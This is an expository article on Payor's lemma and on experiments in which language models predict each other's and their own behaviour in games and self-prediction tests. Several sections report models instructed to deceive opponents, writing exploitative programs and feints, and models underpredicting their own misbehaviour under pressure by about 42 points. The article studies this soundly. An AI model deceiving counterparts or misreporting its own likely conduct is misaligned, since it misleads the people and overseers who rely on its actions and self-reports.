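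The choice of outcome matters because the lemma works equally well for bad outcomes. Suppose x is "everyone defects", and each agent defects once it is confident enough that belief in x would make x true. Then the group provably defects. A commenter on Demski's comparison similarly said that agents that bring about whatever they consider probable will bring about "self-fulfilling doom" if they consider a terrible outcome probable.

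A version for proofs of limited length is also unfinished. In the comments on his 2023 post, Critch conjectured one that combines short, medium and long proof searches, but had not worked out the exact lengths. The LessWrong forum's reference page *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still describes cooperation under uncertainty as something the lemma would provide "if it works out".

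## Language models predicting one another in experiments

The probabilistic version of Payor's lemma assumes agents whose probabilities obey exact rules. Language models don't meet this condition, but they can read an opponent's code or written strategy and estimate what the opponent will do. Researchers have measured how well this works in games and have also tested how well models predict their own behaviour.

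### Reading a program written in advance

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested twelve language models on 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model read a program's Python code and predicted whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds if the other player did. Random guessing would be right half the time. Because a program's name can reveal its strategy, one version of the test removed comments and class names, and another also replaced all remaining names with random strings.

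| Model | Original code, immediate answer | Original code, reasoning first | Scrambled names, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 40.2% | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.7% | 86.3% | 81.7% |
| o4-mini (always reasons first) | – | 87.6% | 84.2% |

The best score in any version was 88.0%, which o4-mini achieved when only the comments and class names were removed. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones would probably do better. Scrambling the names lowered most models' scores by only a few points, which suggests that the models were following the logic of the code.

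The test gives the predictor the full code, as program equilibrium requires. The task is easier than mutual prediction because the programs do not respond to the forecast. A stronger machine is predicting a weaker one, which involves no paradox. The predictor also answers only yes or no, without giving a probability, so the test cannot show whether a model is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong.

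The models were less accurate on the 85 programs that make random choices. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because even someone who understood a program's code perfectly would often mispredict a particular run. For example, a program that cooperates with probability 0.95 in each round has only about a 60% chance of cooperating ten rounds in a row.

### Programs that models write for each other

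In a second experiment, the language model Kimi-K2 wrote the programs for both players. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, the model described a strategy in words and turned it into Python, and the two programs then played ten rounds of a game. The game was either the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, or the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. In the Coin Game, a player gains 1 for taking a coin of its own colour and loses 2 if the opponent takes one of that colour.

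The programs received each other's current code as input, but the model that wrote them had access only to the opponent's program from the previous stage and had to predict how the opponent would revise it. The opponent's behaviour also changed as it responded to the code it had read. Both players ran on Kimi-K2, so each faced programs that it might have written itself. That should make it easier for each player's beliefs to cover the opponent's true behaviour, although the experiment measured payoffs and features of the code, not forecasts.

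Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave each player one of three instructions: maximise your payoff, do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, or do so using deception where it helps. Another model, GPT-4o, then compared each program with the opponent's previous one. After the first stage, it judged only 9.9% of programs to be unrelated to what the opponent had done. Players told not to deceive or exploit mostly wrote defences. Players told to use deception where it helps tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they used feints often.

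One deceptive program in the Coin Game considered each of its possible moves, predicted the opponent's reply by assuming that the opponent would maximize its immediate reward, and chose the move with the best resulting score. This crude model of the opponent avoided an endless regress of simulations, but it was wrong about any opponent that plans ahead.

The programs inspected their opponents' code most at the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, ending up as variants of tit for tat, which depends only on the opponent's last move. The model could still read the previous program before writing a new one, so the programs themselves had less need to inspect their opponents' code.

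Human programmers had also struggled to make use of an opponent's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs of any kind received each other's source code. The top three programs ignored the code and played at random. A 2014 successor gave programs a safe, built-in way to simulate their opponents.

In the Kimi-K2 matches, all three types generally earned the most against cooperative players, but the deceptive players did not do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which instructions would spread in a population where successful types become more common. Plain payoff maximisers took over in the Coin Game, while either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over in the Prisoner's Dilemma, depending on the starting mixture. Calling these results approximate program equilibria, as they do,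 is generous, because a program equilibrium has to withstand every possible program and this calculation compares only three sets of instructions.

### Strategies in plain language

Glass replaces code with short written documents. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either shares them equally with the recipient or takes everything. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both players' documents and decides which choice the dictator's document implies. A player's utility from v units is ln(1 + v), so sharing lowers the dictator's utility by about 0.68 and raises the recipient's by about 3.43. A strategy therefore still gains if it shares with five players for each extra player that shares with it as a result.

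Nine strategies played against one another and against themselves, once in each role.

| Strategy | When it shares | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | If the recipient would share with it | 59.1 |
| Cooperation Coalition | With cooperators, unless they are too generous to others | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | If the recipient would share with a player that always shares | 57.7 |
| Conditional Cooperator | With strategies that reciprocate | 56.3 |
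| Anti-exploiter | With strategies that seem kind or cooperative | 55.6 |
| Universalizability | If copies of the recipient would share with each other | 55.6 |
| Intelligence | With strategies that depend on the recipient in a complex way | 52.9 |
| Generous | Always | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Never | 40.4 |

When Mirror meets its own copy, each shares if and only if the other would. Both sharing and both taking are consistent with this rule, and tracing each copy's reference to the other never determines which happens. FairBot's similar rule has a definite result because it requires a proof, and Löb's theorem guarantees that one exists. Mirror's rule doesn't require a proof, so the judge has to choose between the two outcomes.

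Glass publishes the judge's reasoning for a case with Mirror as the dictator and Universalizability as the recipient. Mirror shares if Universalizability would share with it, which depends on whether copies of Mirror would share with each other, and that question is circular. Claude, the judge, compared Mirror to tit for tat and concluded that they would share. Glass defends this conclusion as what whoever wrote Mirror evidently intended. The defence is reasonable, but the cooperation then comes partly from the judge, as Glass acknowledges. The judge settles the circular question here, as the shared reflective oracle did in the coordination game. Chivalry relies less on the judge, because its choice depends on how the recipient would treat a player whose own behaviour doesn't depend on anyone else's.

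Mirror's decisions match how the other strategies treat it in all eight pairings, but the same model made both decisions in each pair. Changing the judge is a better test of prediction. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original judge on 79 of the 81 decisions, and Claude Fable 5 agreed on 78 (an older model made the eight decisions that Claude Fable 5 declined to make). The two new judges disagreed with each other on five. Generous and Selfish account for 18 of the 81 decisions and require no interpretation, so the new judges disagreed on about 8% of the remaining 63. Two players that each relied on their own judge could expect to misread each other about that often in this set of strategies.

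Agents that predicted each other well did not always cooperate. Cooperation Coalition takes from Generous to discourage indiscriminate sharing, and Chivalry takes from anyone who would take from Generous. Cooperation Coalition and Chivalry therefore take from each other, although neither has misread the other's document and both share with Mirror.

The game meets the simplest form of the shared-code assumption, because the documents are public and make up each player's entire strategy. Behaviour is also stable, because the documents stay fixed once play begins.

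### Predicting a model without readable code

Language models that choose their own actions have no such document. Their behaviour depends on billions of parameters that another model cannot usefully read. If two agents run on similar models, each might instead predict the other by predicting what it would do itself, as the theory of embedded agents suggests. This requires a model to be good at predicting itself, or at least models of its kind.

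*Looking Inward* (2024) found that models without special training were mostly worse at predicting themselves than a rule that always gave the model's most common answer. Models trained on their own behaviour did better, and outperformed other models trained to predict them. The paper interprets this as evidence of privileged access, meaning information about itself that a model has and an outside observer lacks. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a rival explanation, that models are better at predicting similar models and each model is most similar to itself.

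Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran a broader test with nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning. They measured how often each model did certain things in different situations, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected, and correlated these rates with predictions from several sources. A correlation of 1 would mean that predictions rose and fell exactly in line with behaviour, and 0 would mean no relationship.

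| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, from its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| The model, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general, from the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, from the exact questions | 0.35 |
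| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Predictions improved with more information, but not when a model was asked about itself. Predictions based on the exact questions fitted the model's own behaviour only slightly better than other models' behaviour (0.27 against 0.25). The largest models had no greater advantage in predicting themselves. In a smaller test, six models predicted how well named models would answer questions in different subjects. The average correlation was 0.16 when models predicted themselves and 0.15 when they predicted others.

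Similarity between models does help prediction, as the last row shows, but mainly when the observer has measured what the other models do. Even then, on a test of whether agents violate a policy, the other models' behaviour did not help predict the target's, since the correlation between them was −0.09.

Some predictions violate the grain-of-truth condition. On a test of misuse under pressure, every model predicted that it would not misbehave in any of the situations, and the predicted rates of misbehaviour were on average 42 percentage points too low. A player that assigns probability 0 to something that happens cannot correct the error by Bayesian updating.

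Other experiments with strategic play and decisions give more hopeful results about similarity. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) built a short program to describe each player's behaviour and tested it on the others, refitting its parameters to each new player so that only the form of the strategy carried over. The programs for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 were nearly interchangeable, while the program for GPT OSS 120B described the others badly. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a model's beliefs from some of its responses and used them to predict its other responses. More capable models were more consistent, and therefore easier to predict in this way.

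### Is there any privileged access?

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested 18 models on questions such as whether a change to a prompt would change their answer. The models had some skill but failed on simple cases. In one arithmetic problem, a short misleading statement changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models had predicted that their answers would stay the same. Such errors matter in games because an opponent's message also changes the prompt.

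Training improved the scores, but a model did not consistently predict itself better than another model could. A trained Qwen model could predict Llama better than a trained Llama model could. In another pairing, of Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, self-prediction had an advantage on one task.

The best evidence on the other side comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which tested whether a model's explanation of its own answer helps outside models predict its behaviour. These explanations helped more than ones written by other models, even stronger ones. Part of the advantage may come from the model's record of its own reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 family, which has no such record. A model may therefore be able to explain a particular answer better than an outsider can and still be unable to forecast how often it will do something.

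### The argument that models are self-predictors

Some AI researchers argue that language models are self-predictors by nature. A model produces text by giving a probability to each possible next word and sampling one from those probabilities. When the text controls tools, the words are also actions, so the model acts by predicting what it will do. These researchers also argue that training pushes models to anticipate what users expect of them, which requires them to have some model of themselves.

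Measurements give limited support to this argument about how to describe language models. Its first step is true almost by definition, since a model's next word comes from the same probabilities that are supposed to predict it. But the model may not have access to those probabilities when it answers a question about itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an experiment by Song and colleagues that compared models' judgments about grammar with the probabilities they gave to sentences. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a rate, such as giving in to 30% of objections, is hard for a model to report because it shows up only across many conversations, so no single computation in the model represents it.

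Training a model to predict its own behaviour can also make those predictions out of date, because the training may change the behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to make some accurate predictions, but their behaviour also changed, so their predictions partly described the models as they were before training. A correct self-description would have to be a fixed point, meaning that it stays true after the model has learned it. The problem may be small when training changes a model only slightly. In one experiment, Zeng and colleagues updated the behavioural records during training and found that this made no significant difference.

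### Opponents that gain from being unpredictable

None of these experiments measures forecasts of an opponent that benefits when the forecasts are wrong. The programs in the 239-program test had no stake in the result. In the dictator game, players do better when the judge understands them, because a cooperative strategy that the judge misreads loses 3.43 each time. In the self-prediction tests, the researchers measured behaviour separately from the forecast, so a model could not respond to a prediction about it. The deceptive Kimi-K2 players come closest to such an opponent, but their payoffs do not measure how well either side predicted the other.

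A language model's accuracy at predicting cooperative or indifferent targets is a poor guide to its accuracy against a target that is trying to avoid prediction. Suppose Matcher uses a model that is right about 88% of fixed programs, and Evader can put the same question to the same model. If the model always gives the same answer, Evader wins every round, as it did when it could read Matcher's forecast. If the answer varies at random, Evader can ask many times, find the more common prediction and do the opposite, so Matcher wins at most half the rounds. Even without access to the model, Evader can limit Matcher to half the rounds on average by tossing a coin.
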